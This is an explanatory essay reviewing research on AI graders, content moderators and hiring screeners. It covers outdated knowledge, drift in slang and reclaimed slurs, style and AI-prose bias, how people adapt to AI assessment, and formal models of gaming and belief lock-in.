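Models do better on recent medical changes. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) uses 630 cases built around revisions to BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors. On average, seven Gemini models followed the revised advice 71% of the time from memory, perhaps because many of the revisions adopted evidence that had been public for a while. Web search added 4.6 percentage points, and supplying the revised guideline added 15. Here too, every model did worse with the superseded guideline than with no guideline.

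Medical answers change often enough for outdated grading to be a problem. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) collected 1,535 questions that systematic reviews of medical research had answered, and the verdict on 512 of them had changed. The most common change was from "not enough evidence" to a definite answer. A student who gives the newer verdict would look overconfident to a grader that relies on the earlier one, and the grader can easily mistake the more recent answer for poor reasoning.

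Models sometimes miss part of a new guideline even when it is in the prompt. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 real guideline revisions, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98% of the revisions but fully incorporated only 78%, leaving out details such as which patients the new advice covers. Its answers were clinically correct 92% of the time, so most of the omissions were harmless.

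Marking seems to be easier than answering. Two clinicians and GPT-5 marked the same 300 answers from that study. GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians' joint verdict on clinical correctness in 90% of cases, while the clinicians agreed with each other in 86% before discussing their differences. GPT-5 was also slightly more lenient, judging that 57% of the answers fully included the revision, compared with 52% for the clinicians.

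In the German study, a Gemini model marked the answers against reference solutions, and a legal expert independently marked a sample. The two agreed most closely on the questions about recent amendments. Both results suggest that a recent model with up-to-date reference solutions competently marks questions whose correct answers have changed, although AI models wrote the answers in both studies.

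A grader can also make the mistake of applying current law to older events. The law that governs a case is often the law at the time of the events, so the right answer to an exam question set in 2017 may be wrong for the same events today. Prior and colleagues found that models often applied the current rule to such questions. Jung, Yoon and Cho (2026), in *CALRK-Bench*, found the same in Korean law with multiple-choice questions on which guessing would score 25%. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 got 60% right when the newer rule governed the case and 5% when the older one did. With slightly more reasoning, it got 75% and 43%. A law school that only told its grader to prefer the latest law would replace errors from using outdated law with errors from applying new law to older events.

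### Small changes of wording

Many revisions change a recommendation only slightly, by turning "consider" into "offer" or extending the advice to a few more patients. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges notice differences of this size. The study used edited sentences, not facts that change over time. Seven judges decided whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only the style, and others changed what the claim asserted.

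When the researchers set the judges to ignore at least 90% of the style edits, the judges changed their verdicts for only 32% of the edits that altered the meaning. They detected edits that broadened a claim more reliably than edits that made it sound more certain. Zeng and colleagues found a related weakness in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It kept outdated content in 11% of its answers when a revision changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, compared with 3% when the revision added a new recommendation.

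The mammogram revision was partly of this kind, since it changed screening at 42 from an individual choice to a firm recommendation. A grader that can't tell the two apart might pass a student who gives the 2024 advice, but it would also pass one who gives the 2016 advice. The better-informed student wouldn't lose marks, but would get no advantage from being up to date.

### Detecting stale knowledge inside the model

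Grading without a reference answer would be safer if AI graders could detect when their information is out of date. Their confidence is little help in detecting this, because a model can repeat an outdated fact as fluently as a current one.

In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) found a more useful signal in the models' internal activity. They collected 1,342 facts that can change, such as who coaches a team or owns a company, and trained a simple classifier on the numbers inside the model as it answered. Given one fact that had changed since the model's cutoff and one that had not, the classifier scored the changed fact higher 80% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. Methods based on the model's confidence or consistency did so 49% to 56% of the time, about the same as guessing.

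The model has presumably not read about most of these changes, so the classifier may be detecting signs that a change was likely. Those signs would still be useful for deciding what to look up. In a simulation where the model could check only a fifth of its facts, the classifier found 63% of the stale ones, compared with 49% for a simpler method based on how often each type of fact changes.

Elbadry and colleagues tested six open models with cutoffs between 2022 and 2024, but didn't test them as graders. The method also needs access to a model's internals, which a school that rents a grader over the internet normally doesn't have. It is also unclear whether the signal extends from football coaches to clinical guidelines, which don't have terms of office.

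### Evidence from real people

None of these studies measured how often AI graders fail real students or job candidates for correct new answers. Almost all the examinees were language models. None of the studies looked at hiring, though an applicant who lists a qualification newer than the AI screener could face the same problem.

The study by Bergamaschi and colleagues comes closest to testing this on people. Nine primary care doctors wrote treatment plans for 200 invented patients, and a Gemini model marked the plans against BMJ Best Practice. Only 50.5% of the plans fully met the standard. The researchers attributed this mainly to omissions, often in specialist cases outside the doctors' usual work. They did not look for plans that were correct according to evidence newer than the reference. They had also checked the model's marking against human ratings only on plans written by AI, and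 doctors tend to write shorter notes.

An examination board could run the missing experiment with scripts it already has. It would choose questions whose accepted answer changed between two sittings, find the scripts that gave the new answer, and have an AI grader mark each one three times, with no reference answer, with the old one and with the current one. Examiners would need to confirm that the answers deserved the marks. With a few hundred scripts per question, the board could fill in the mammogram table with its own figures.

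## Do AI moderators keep up with changing language and norms?

A platform can easily edit its content policy, but the policy rarely says what each word means. In Britain, "gammon" is a kind of ham and, more recently, a political insult. An AI moderator may leave the insult up if it has learned mostly the older sense, or take down a recipe if it has learned mostly the newer one.

### How a policy becomes a decision

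A trained classifier scores each new post, and if the score is above a threshold, the platform removes the post or sends it to a person. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) explains that the classifier learns a boundary specific to one labelling scheme, so a change of policy can require new labels and more training.

A language model can instead read the policy each time it judges a post. The prompt contains the policy, the post, the permitted verdicts and sometimes a few similar past decisions, so an edited rule applies from the next post. But if a rule forbids "demeaning people because of their religion", the model relies on what it learned in training to judge whether a particular word demeans anybody. Staff can add a note about the word only if they have noticed that its meaning has changed.

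This flexibility can reduce accuracy. In October 2025, OpenAI released two models that moderate content by reading a policy. According to its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still do better than these models. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that a small change in a policy's wording can alter a language model's decisions about posts that the change was not meant to affect.

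*Case as Judge* proposes a compromise where the system finds stored past cases similar to a new post and classifies the post by a vote among their labels. When the policy changes, the platform relabels the old cases instead of retraining the model. But the system still measures similarity with a model that has a fixed training date, so it might not match a new insult to the relevant old cases.

### When the rule changes

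In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that claimed COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in late May, when the origin of the virus was under renewed investigation. The claim was still unproven, but Facebook had treated an open question as settled, and the earlier removals looked wrong even to people who doubted the claim. If a language model had been applying the policy, staff could have reversed the rule by deleting one line.

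Giving a model a new policy works only if the model follows it instead of its defaults. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, tested this with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They first asked each model, with no policy, whether to remove or allow each of 500 posts from a hate speech collection. They then supplied a stricter or a more permissive policy and counted how many decisions changed. The models changed 48% to 73% of the decisions that the researchers counted as conflicting with the new policy, depending on the model and the policy.

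Models may follow a new policy considerably better than these figures suggest. The figures imply that a quarter to a half of a policy change would fail, but Barreto and colleagues counted too many decisions as conflicts. For the stricter policy, they included every post that the model had at first allowed, even harmless posts that a stricter policy would also allow. One version of Llama, which they had trained further on examples of the stricter policy, changed only 21% of 127 decisions, but 99 of the 127 were about posts that were neither hateful nor offensive. It changed 22 of the other 28, so about a fifth of the decisions that should have changed did not.

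### Hate speech from 2017 to 2022

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models cope with changes in language. Twenty models classified English-language Reddit posts from a Singaporean collection, written between 2017 and 2022. Most models scored lower at detecting hateful posts from later years. GPT-4o, the best overall, scored 0.76 on posts from 2017 and 0.60 on posts from 2022.

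GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, after all the posts were written, so a simple lack of data is an unlikely cause. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely on older associations because their training text contains more of them. Gammon, for example, appears in that text far more often as ham than as an insult. If they are right, a later cutoff would help only slowly, because newer usage would still be a small part of the training text.

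However, most of GPT-4o's fall has a duller explanation. The score is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that really are hateful) with recall (the share of hateful posts that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision depends on how common hateful posts are. If a sample contains fewer of them, a model whose error rates on hateful and non-hateful posts haven't changed will make fewer correct flags and more false ones, so its F1 will fall even though it is no worse.

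The share of hateful posts in the sample did fall, from about 50% in 2017 to about 29% in 2022. These figures can be inferred from the scores of FLAN-T5-small, one of the 20 models, which never labeled a post hateful. For such a model, the F1 on non-hateful posts is 2p/(1 + p), where p is their share of the sample. Its scores of 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022 imply that p rose from about 50% to 71%. With these shares, one can work out how GPT-4o classified posts in each year.

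| | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts in the sample | about 50% | about 29% |
| Hateful posts that GPT-4o flagged | 81% | 81% |
| Other posts that GPT-4o flagged | 31% | 36% |
| GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| F1 if only the mix of posts had changed | 0.76 | 0.63 |

About four-fifths of the fall therefore comes from the mix of posts. These figures are estimates, because Di Bonaventura and colleagues left out answers that did not follow the instructions, so FLAN-T5-small's sample could differ slightly from GPT-4o's. But the same calculation gives similar results for two other systems. mT0-large, which the researchers use to illustrate the decline, caught about 49% of hateful posts in both years, and Perspective API, Google's toxicity scorer, caught about a third in both.

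The share of hateful posts that GPT-4o caught was no smaller in 2022, although it should have been if older usage were making models miss new insults. Its rate of false alarms rose slightly. Older usage may still matter for particular words, but these scores are not good evidence of it.

### New words, and old words with a second meaning

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also tested newly coined words, using 341 pairs of sentences. The second sentence in each pair replaced an ordinary word with a recent one, such as "doomscrolling", without changing the meaning, so a good moderator should give both the same verdict. GPT-4o changed its verdict on 9% of the pairs, and six of the 20 models did so on more than 10%. Perspective API, an older kind of system, changed its verdict on only 3% and had the best overall score.

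Some of these changes would probably have happened with any change of wording. Judging by the scores of the models that gave every sentence the same verdict, only about 6% of the sentences were hateful, so the test mainly measured how new words affect verdicts on harmless posts. It provides little evidence about new slurs, which moderators most need to learn.

A familiar word with a new meaning may be even harder for AI moderators to catch, because the word itself doesn't look new. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, compiled 19 such words, including "snowflake" and "ratchet", which have become insults but kept their ordinary meanings. Banning these words would also remove many harmless posts, such as those about weather and tools.

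Franzese and colleagues also describe the opposite of the gammon problem, which is that language models tend to assume a word that is offensive today always was. To stop this distorting their list, the researchers hid the words from the model and showed it only the dictionary definitions. A platform that searched people's old posts with a model that makes this error might punish somebody for using a word years before it became an insult.

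Newer training data does not solve this problem. In a test in *ParsHate* (2026), a collection of Persian posts from 2013 to 2022, models trained on recent posts did worse on earlier ones. Training on all the years together gave more consistent results. This may not matter to a platform that moderates only current posts, but one that also reviews its archive needs labelled examples from the whole period.

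### Slurs that communities have reclaimed

A slur can be an attack, but members of the group it targets may also use it for themselves with pride or affection, which linguists call reclaiming it. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight AI systems and Perspective API on 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and the majority considered the slur reclaimed in about 59% of the posts.

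No system agreed reliably with the community. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did worst on the n-word, where almost all of them were at or below chance. Labeling every post as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time, and only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system beat that, after Chance and Chang had added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard, an open moderation model, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Its developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, not to moderate posts, but platforms do reuse such models for other purposes.

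The comparison put the models at a slight disadvantage because the community members had to assume that the author belonged to the group, and the basic prompt left this out. The longer prompt included it and also defined reclaimed and derogatory use. With the longer prompt, four systems improved and two got worse. Two others, WildGuard and Meta's LlamaGuard 3, have fixed policies that a prompt can't change. Because the longer prompt added the assumption and the definitions together, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the definitions.

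The definitions had a clearer effect on the reasons the models gave. Their explanations repeated many words from the prompt, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion". "Reclamatory" became the most distinctive word in the explanations for calling n-word posts *derogatory*. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify a decision more than how they make it. A user who received such an explanation for a removal might think the moderator had carefully considered reclaimed use, when it had mostly repeated its instructions.

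That conclusion is slightly too negative about the systems that improved. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, went from an F1 of 0.45 to 0.64 when the researchers added a line saying that reclaimed use is not a violation. They attribute the gain to general leniency, because the model also became less likely to flag derogatory posts. But its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and only 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the line did make it slightly better at telling them apart.

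### Newer models and written exceptions

Most of these systems date from 2024 or earlier, and models have improved greatly since. The closest results for newer models come from *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026). Badhe and Tiwari gave three recent models a written policy with three categories (hate speech, offensive and normal) and 500 posts from HateXplain, a research collection. They then looked at the 137 posts that mention a protected group but are not labelled as hate speech in the collection.

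| Model | Marked as hate speech, policy only | Marked as hate speech, with added rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 17% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 49% | 34% |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 26% |

These error rates are high for recent models, but many of the posts are labeled offensive in the collection, and some platforms would remove those anyway. People also disagree about where the line between offensive and hateful falls. The labels didn't come from members of the groups concerned, so the results don't show how newer models handle reclaimed slurs in particular.

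A stronger model wrote the added rules, about ten short ones, after studying the moderator's mistakes on 480 labelled posts. The moderator had to check the exceptions in each part of the policy before the violations. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the rules corrected 79 of the 500 decisions but made 37 correct ones wrong. Specific exceptions helped all three of these models, which is encouraging because short definitions did little for some of the older systems that Chance and Chang tested.

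But the exceptions came from posts that people had already labelled. If a community starts using a word differently, somebody has to notice, collect examples and label them before anyone can write the exception. Badhe and Tiwari's method needs hundreds of labelled posts where a classifier needs thousands, so an update takes less work, but the delay before anyone notices the change is the same. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that AI "can only look backward", and that communities therefore still need to deliberate about their rules and hear appeals. The claim about looking backward is about right for the meanings of words but too strong for rules, since people can write a rule for a situation that has not yet arisen.

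### Perspective API, one score for many sites

Perspective API is the closest thing moderation has had to a common standard. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017. A website sends it a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", which Jigsaw defines as rudeness or unreasonableness likely to make people leave a discussion. The service was free and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day, from users including the New York Times and Vox Media. This history comes from *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service.

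Each site using Perspective could choose its own threshold, so a comment with a score of 0.8 might be removed from a strict site and stay up on a lenient one. But the scores ranked comments in the same order on every site, so any group whose comments Perspective scored too high was at a disadvantage on all of them. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Jigsaw published the problem and ran a public competition to reduce it. Later researchers still found that Perspective flagged reclaimed slurs and African-American English too often.

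Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users a version number or a full list of changes. In 2023 Luiza Pozzobon and colleagues used the current version to re-score a well-known set of text prompts that researchers had scored some years earlier. About 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 the other way, so the number labelled toxic had fallen by 49%. These prompts were not comments removed from a site, but a site that had used the earlier version with the same threshold had probably held back many comments that the later version would have accepted, and had no notice that they might be worth reviewing.

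Perspective's standard changed a lot, which counts against the simplest fear, that an AI moderator's standard will stay fixed. Retraining the model was also reasonable, because slurs and coded language change. The problem was that users couldn't tell when the standard had changed, or choose to keep the old one.

Perspective's earlier judgements may persist in newer language models. Hartmann and colleagues report that AI developers, including Google and DeepMind, used Perspective to filter training text for language models. A filter that wrongly flags African-American English removes some of it from the next model's training text. Researchers then used Perspective to check whether the resulting models were toxic, but this check could not detect the gap that the filtering had helped to create. Platforms are now replacing Perspective with language models, some of which may have been trained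 on text that it filtered. Its old standard could plausibly remain in use this way after the product is gone, but nobody has measured how much the filtering contributes to the poor results on the n-word.

Jigsaw will switch the service off on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool. Jigsaw offers no help with moving to another service. On the support forum of Discourse, whose software runs many online communities, administrators who ask about a replacement are advised to use a general language model. The closure will reduce monoculture if they choose different models and write different policies, but not if most of them choose the same cheap model with a standard prompt.

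### Equally accurate moderators that disagree

The choice of model matters a great deal for individual posts, even if every candidate is equally accurate. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times on the same examples, changing only the random seed, a number that sets some of the model's starting weights and the order in which it processes the examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as the best public model of the time.

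On 34% of posts, at least two of the 35 versions disagreed. That figure grows with the number of versions compared, and an average pair disagreed on only 8% of posts. Accidents of training affected more than just the hard cases, since the versions sometimes disagreed about posts on which all the human labellers had agreed.

These models were small, and their benchmark, a public model, was right on only 58% to 68% of posts in three of the four test collections. Today's AI moderators should make fewer accidental mistakes. The experiment is still useful because it separates chance from every other reason for disagreement. The versions had the same design, the same examples and nearly the same accuracy, so nobody could have known in advance which one a platform should use.

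Where the versions disagreed, the typical split was about 30 to 5. Suppose 5 of the 35 versions would remove a particular harmless post, and its author publishes it on four platforms. If all four platforms use the same randomly chosen version, the post has a 1 in 7 chance of being removed from all of them. If each platform picks its own version at random, that chance falls to 1 in 2,401, but the chance that at least one platform removes the post rises to 46%.

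Random variation gives much less protection when moderators' understanding of language is out of date, as with the examination boards whose graders all predated an accepted answer. All 35 versions learned from the same labelled examples, so most would probably misjudge posts using a slur that a community reclaimed after those examples were labelled. To protect people who use the reclaimed word, at least one platform would need a moderator trained on newer examples or given a written exception for it.

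## Do AI assessors push people towards one style and one set of opinions?

AI assessors might narrow how people write, and perhaps what they think. A student who loses marks for slang can stop using it, and an applicant can write the sort of letter that seems to score well. This entrenches a standard only if assessors reward some styles or opinions over others, people adapt, and what they then write shapes later assessors. There is fairly good evidence that assessors reward certain styles and that people adapt, but much less that assessors reward certain opinions or that the adapted writing affects later models.

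### Marks for style

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote every answer three times, once with grammar mistakes, once in slang and once in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They had two open models mark all the versions out of 10, with instructions to judge only the content and not to penalise informal or non-standard English.

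| Change to the essay | Average loss, Llama 3.3 70B | Average loss, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Llama deducted about two points for slang from nearly every informal essay, with a standard deviation of only about 0.45 points. Jadhav and colleagues compare this loss to the difference between a B+ and a C+. Changing the grader might not help much, since an American company's model and a Chinese company's model, trained on quite different text, penalised the same things in the same order.

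In mathematics and programming, the only deduction unlikely to be due to chance was the 0.40 points Qwen took off for non-native phrasing in mathematics. These results may make the models look fairer than they are, because the models gave most mathematics answers nearly full marks and their marks barely correlated with the researchers' own.

The essay result also has a weakness, because no human marked the rewritten versions. Turning an argument into slang can make it vaguer, so a careful teacher might have deducted marks too. Still, the graders failed to ignore style despite explicit instructions to do so. Newer models may follow such instructions better, since GPT-5 followed reference answers that GPT-4o often overrode, but this test included only the two older models.

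One possible cause is that models score text higher when they can predict it. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-4 gives higher scores to text with lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the words that come next. Unusual phrases raise perplexity whether they are good or bad.

Human readers with a rubric can have similar preferences to AI assessors. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three students of Korean language and literature marked 30 essays, 24 by language models and six by students. On average, the models' essays scored higher on formal features and organisation. The student essays scored as high or higher on creativity and natural phrasing, the criteria on which the markers agreed least. A school that wants consistent marks has a reason to give more weight to the criteria on which markers agree, and that would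 favour tidy prose even without an AI grader.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that language models were consistently harsher than human raters about grammar and conventions. It suggests measuring the difference on a small set of human-marked essays and correcting for it. Adding the same amount to every mark would fix a grader that is too harsh with everyone, but it would leave a student who writes informally just as far behind other students.

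### Marks for opinions

There is little evidence on whether AI graders' marks depend on which side an essay takes. The obvious test is to have a grader mark two equally good essays that argue opposite sides, but none of the studies below did this. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) examined how AI judges respond to labels naming a text's author. It avoided sensitive topics, partly because the paper's author was worried about being banned by the AI companies.

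Models have leanings that could affect a mark. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked nine models to choose a side on 107 contested American issues. In 39% of model-issue pairs, the model chose the same side at least 95% of the time. On 21 issues, including school book bans and whether golf is a sport, every model that answered the full set was this consistent. But forcing a choice can make a slight leaning look strong.

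Different companies' models also tend to agree with one another. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics and then rate how much they agreed with each one. When the models were not told who had written a statement, their average agreement was above 90%. The main exception was Taiwan, where DeepSeek's model rated its agreement with Grok's statements at only 56%. But since the models wrote all the statements, the test did not cover the range of opinions that a class of students might express.

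A grader can disagree with an essay and still give it a high mark. Triedman and Shmatikov found that arguments in the prompt often changed a model's stance, so an essay might persuade the model grading it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), an AI judge rated arguments that went against the debating models' own beliefs as clearer and better supported than arguments that matched those beliefs. The judge may not have shared the debaters' beliefs, but the result is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that AI graders give higher marks to opinions they agree with.

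There is better evidence that models expect certain opinions from certain people. In one of Germani and Spitale's examples, DeepSeek's model gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence an agreement score of 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was described as "a person from China". The model's reasoning was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. All four models gave lower agreement scores overall when the author was described as Chinese. A school can mostly avoid this problem by removing names and nationalities before grading, though an essay may still reveal where its author comes from.

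### Applications written by AI

If screeners prefer the way AI writes, applicants have a reason to let AI write for them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés people had written before language models were common. They had several models write a new opening summary for each résumé from the rest of its contents. They then had each model compare its own summary with the applicant's and pick the stronger one.

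Xu and colleagues define bias as the share of choices that went to the model's own summary minus the share that went to the person's. After they adjusted for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, the larger models' bias was between 67% and 82%. GPT-4o's bias was 82%, meaning it chose its own summary 91% of the time. In a smaller check with human readers, the models still tended to choose their own summaries when the readers preferred the applicant's.

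The models seem mainly to favour AI prose in general, so "self-preference" is a slightly misleading name for this bias. When they compared their own summaries with those of other models, the bias was much smaller and sometimes reversed. GPT-4o, for example, preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. None of these biases between models was statistically significant when measured against human readers' choices. A shared preference for AI prose is worse for variety than self-preference would be, because if each screener favoured only its own style, employers with different screeners would at least reward different styles.

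An applicant's choice of chatbot can still affect how AI assessors judge an application, even though that choice has nothing to do with the job. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write applications and nine models assess them, for ten jobs with fifty candidates each. The assessors favoured the work of certain models regardless of how good the candidates were, though some assessors did this much more than others.

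These preferences may be weaker in real hiring, where applicants differ in more than their prose. In the main experiment by Xu and colleagues, the model was given only two summaries of the same person, so it had to choose based on the writing. They also simulated shortlists in 24 occupations and found that applicants who used the screener's own model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those who wrote for themselves. But each simulated pool also contained two versions of every candidate.

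Telling the screener to ignore who or what wrote the text reduced the bias from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B. A majority vote between GPT-4o and two very small models reduced the bias from GPT-4o's original 82% to 30%, but replacing the small models with two coin tosses would have reduced it to 41%. A panel can be less biased just because most of its members are bad at telling the summaries apart, so an employer would need to check that the panel still recognises good applicants.

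### How people present themselves to an AI

People also change what they say about themselves. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants in total. In most of them, participants learned that either an AI or a person would assess them, and then described how they approach tasks. Those who expected an AI described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive.

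| Study | People | Measure | AI assessor | Human assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers applying for a real job as an event planner | 278 | Self-rating from 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical) | 4.41 | 4.02 |
| Imagined college application | 513 | Analytical approach, 1 to 7 | 6.00 | 5.59 |
| First stage of a two-stage survey | 1,138 | Analytical approach, 1 to 7 | 5.85 | 5.60 |
| Ranking task for entry to a paid research pool | 1,789 | Sum of ranks, lower is more analytical | 16 | 18 |

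In the ranking task, people ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive. The ranks of the analytical ones can add up to anything from 10 to 26, and someone with no preference would average 18. This study is the most convincing because the assignment was random and a better performance could get people into the pool. Goergen and colleagues could not guarantee random assignment with the freelancers.

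The effects are consistent but small to moderate. In the two-stage survey, people who expected no assessment scored 5.42. Compared with that baseline, expecting an AI assessor shifted scores by 0.43 points and expecting a human one shifted them by 0.18. People seem to change how they present themselves for any assessor, and more so for an AI. Participants also described themselves to an AI as less creative and less attentive to ethical and social considerations, though these results were exploratory.

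This could change who gets the job. Goergen and colleagues took people who had faced both kinds of assessor, several days apart, and imagined an employer that accepts only scores above 6. They found that 27% would pass with the AI but not with the human. This figure should be read cautiously, because people's answers vary from one survey to the next and some people must have passed only with the human. Among people who switched assessors, the average shift was 0.48 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.17. If the shifts were roughly normally distributed, about a third of people described themselves as *less* analytical to the AI.

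These people were guessing what an AI rewards, since nobody had told them how it would score them. People who guess wrong make themselves look worse, for example by playing down their intuition to an AI that rewards it. When Goergen and colleagues asked participants to consider that the AI might be good at the opposite of what they expected, the difference between how people presented themselves to AI and human assessors disappeared. Having a human make the final decision reduced the difference but did not remove it.

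In the University of St.Gallen's *artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*, de Bellis says that "we become what we believe AI wants to see" and lose our humanity in the process. That claim is much stronger than a shift of half a point on a seven-point scale supports. A shift in the average also doesn't mean that people have become more alike, because if everyone moves half a point the same way, the group is as varied as before. To show convergence, researchers would also have to find that the spread of answers had narrowed.

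Some people avoid the assessment. *Better Together* (2025) describes an experiment by Hardy and colleagues with about 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. Requiring a recorded interview that an AI would evaluate reduced the share who continued by about 53%, and the effect was largest among the best-qualified applicants and women. Some of those who dropped out may have disliked talking to a recording more than being evaluated by an AI. Either way, the employer had a narrower group of applicants before the AI scored anyone.

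### When a score rewards improvement and when it rewards gaming

It is often good that people adapt to an assessment. Exams, for example, are supposed to make students study. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) worked out when a scoring rule can reward improvement rather than gaming.

In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. The evaluator cannot see the effort, only features such as test scores, and each feature depends on the actions like this:

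feature i = fᵢ(α₁ᵢx₁ + α₂ᵢx₂ + …)

Here x₁ is the effort the person puts into the first action, and α₁ᵢ is how much that action contributes to feature i. The function fᵢ always rises, but may rise more slowly as effort increases. The evaluator turns the features into a score, and the person chooses the effort that gives the highest score.

Their main example is a course with a test and homework. A student can study, which helps with both, or cheat on the test, or look up the homework answers online. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of looking things up adds 3 to the homework. If only the test counts, the student gains more by cheating. If both count equally, an hour of study adds 4 points in total and an hour of either kind of cheating adds 3, so the student studies.

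Now suppose that an hour of study adds only 1 point to each. Half an hour of each kind of cheating adds 1.5 points to both, which beats an hour of study however the teacher weights them. In this example, suitable weights exist only if

(study's gain on the test ÷ cheating's gain) + (study's gain on homework ÷ looking up's gain) ≥ 1.

The sum is 4/3 in the first case and 2/3 in the second. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove in general that a rule can encourage the effort the evaluator wants unless people can improve their features by moving that effort to something else. If any rule that never lowers the score for better features can encourage that effort, a simple weighted sum can too.

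Changing the weights in an AI grader's rubric will not always reward thinking over polishing. If a chatbot can polish an essay in a minute and raise its marks for clarity, structure and evidence, no weighting will make an hour of thinking the better choice. The school needs to assess something that polishing does not improve, such as a conversation about the essay. Employers may face a similar problem. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) describes a model in which AI makes applications less informative, so the firm relies more on experience and may reject beginners who would have done well. A fairly cheap extra assessment can give them another chance.

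Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that keeping the rule secret is a poor solution, because people learn about it from the decisions and insiders learn first. Another reason, from experiments by Goergen and colleagues, is that people who don't know the rule make one up.

The model takes the evaluator's view of good effort as given. If a grader rewards an outdated answer and students work hard to learn it, the grading rule counts as a success. So the model can help a school get students to learn what it wants them to learn, but not decide whether they should learn it.

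### The Lock-in Hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model of an idea close to the value lock-in argument of 2021. Lock-in here means that a belief becomes dominant and hard to change, even if the evidence is against it.

Their model has N members, one AI and N − 1 people, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each member gets a new, slightly inaccurate measurement every round. The people tell the AI their estimates and how confident they are. The AI combines these with its own evidence and reports the result to everyone, and each person combines that report with their own measurements. The AI multiplies each person's stated confidence by λ₁, and the people multiply the AI's by λ₂. A value of 0.1 means heavy discounting, and 1 means full trust.

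The trouble is that people treat the AI's report as independent evidence although it contains their own earlier estimates, and the AI makes the same mistake about them. Suppose one person becomes more confident by one unit. The AI's confidence rises by λ₁, and each of the N − 1 people then becomes more confident by λ₁λ₂. After one round trip, the original unit has become (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units in total. The echo therefore grows without any new evidence if

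(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

Above this threshold, the echo grows exponentially while real measurements add confidence only at a steady rate, so early errors come to outweigh everything people learn later. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group almost surely never settles on the truth in this case, but almost surely does at or below the threshold.

With 100 users and one AI (N = 101), the threshold is reached when both trust values are 0.1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If both are 0.11, the echo grows by 21% on each round trip and is about ten times as large after twelve, while at 0.09 it shrinks by 19% each time. Qiu and colleagues call the condition for growth fairly weak, because it can be met even when everyone discounts what they hear almost tenfold.

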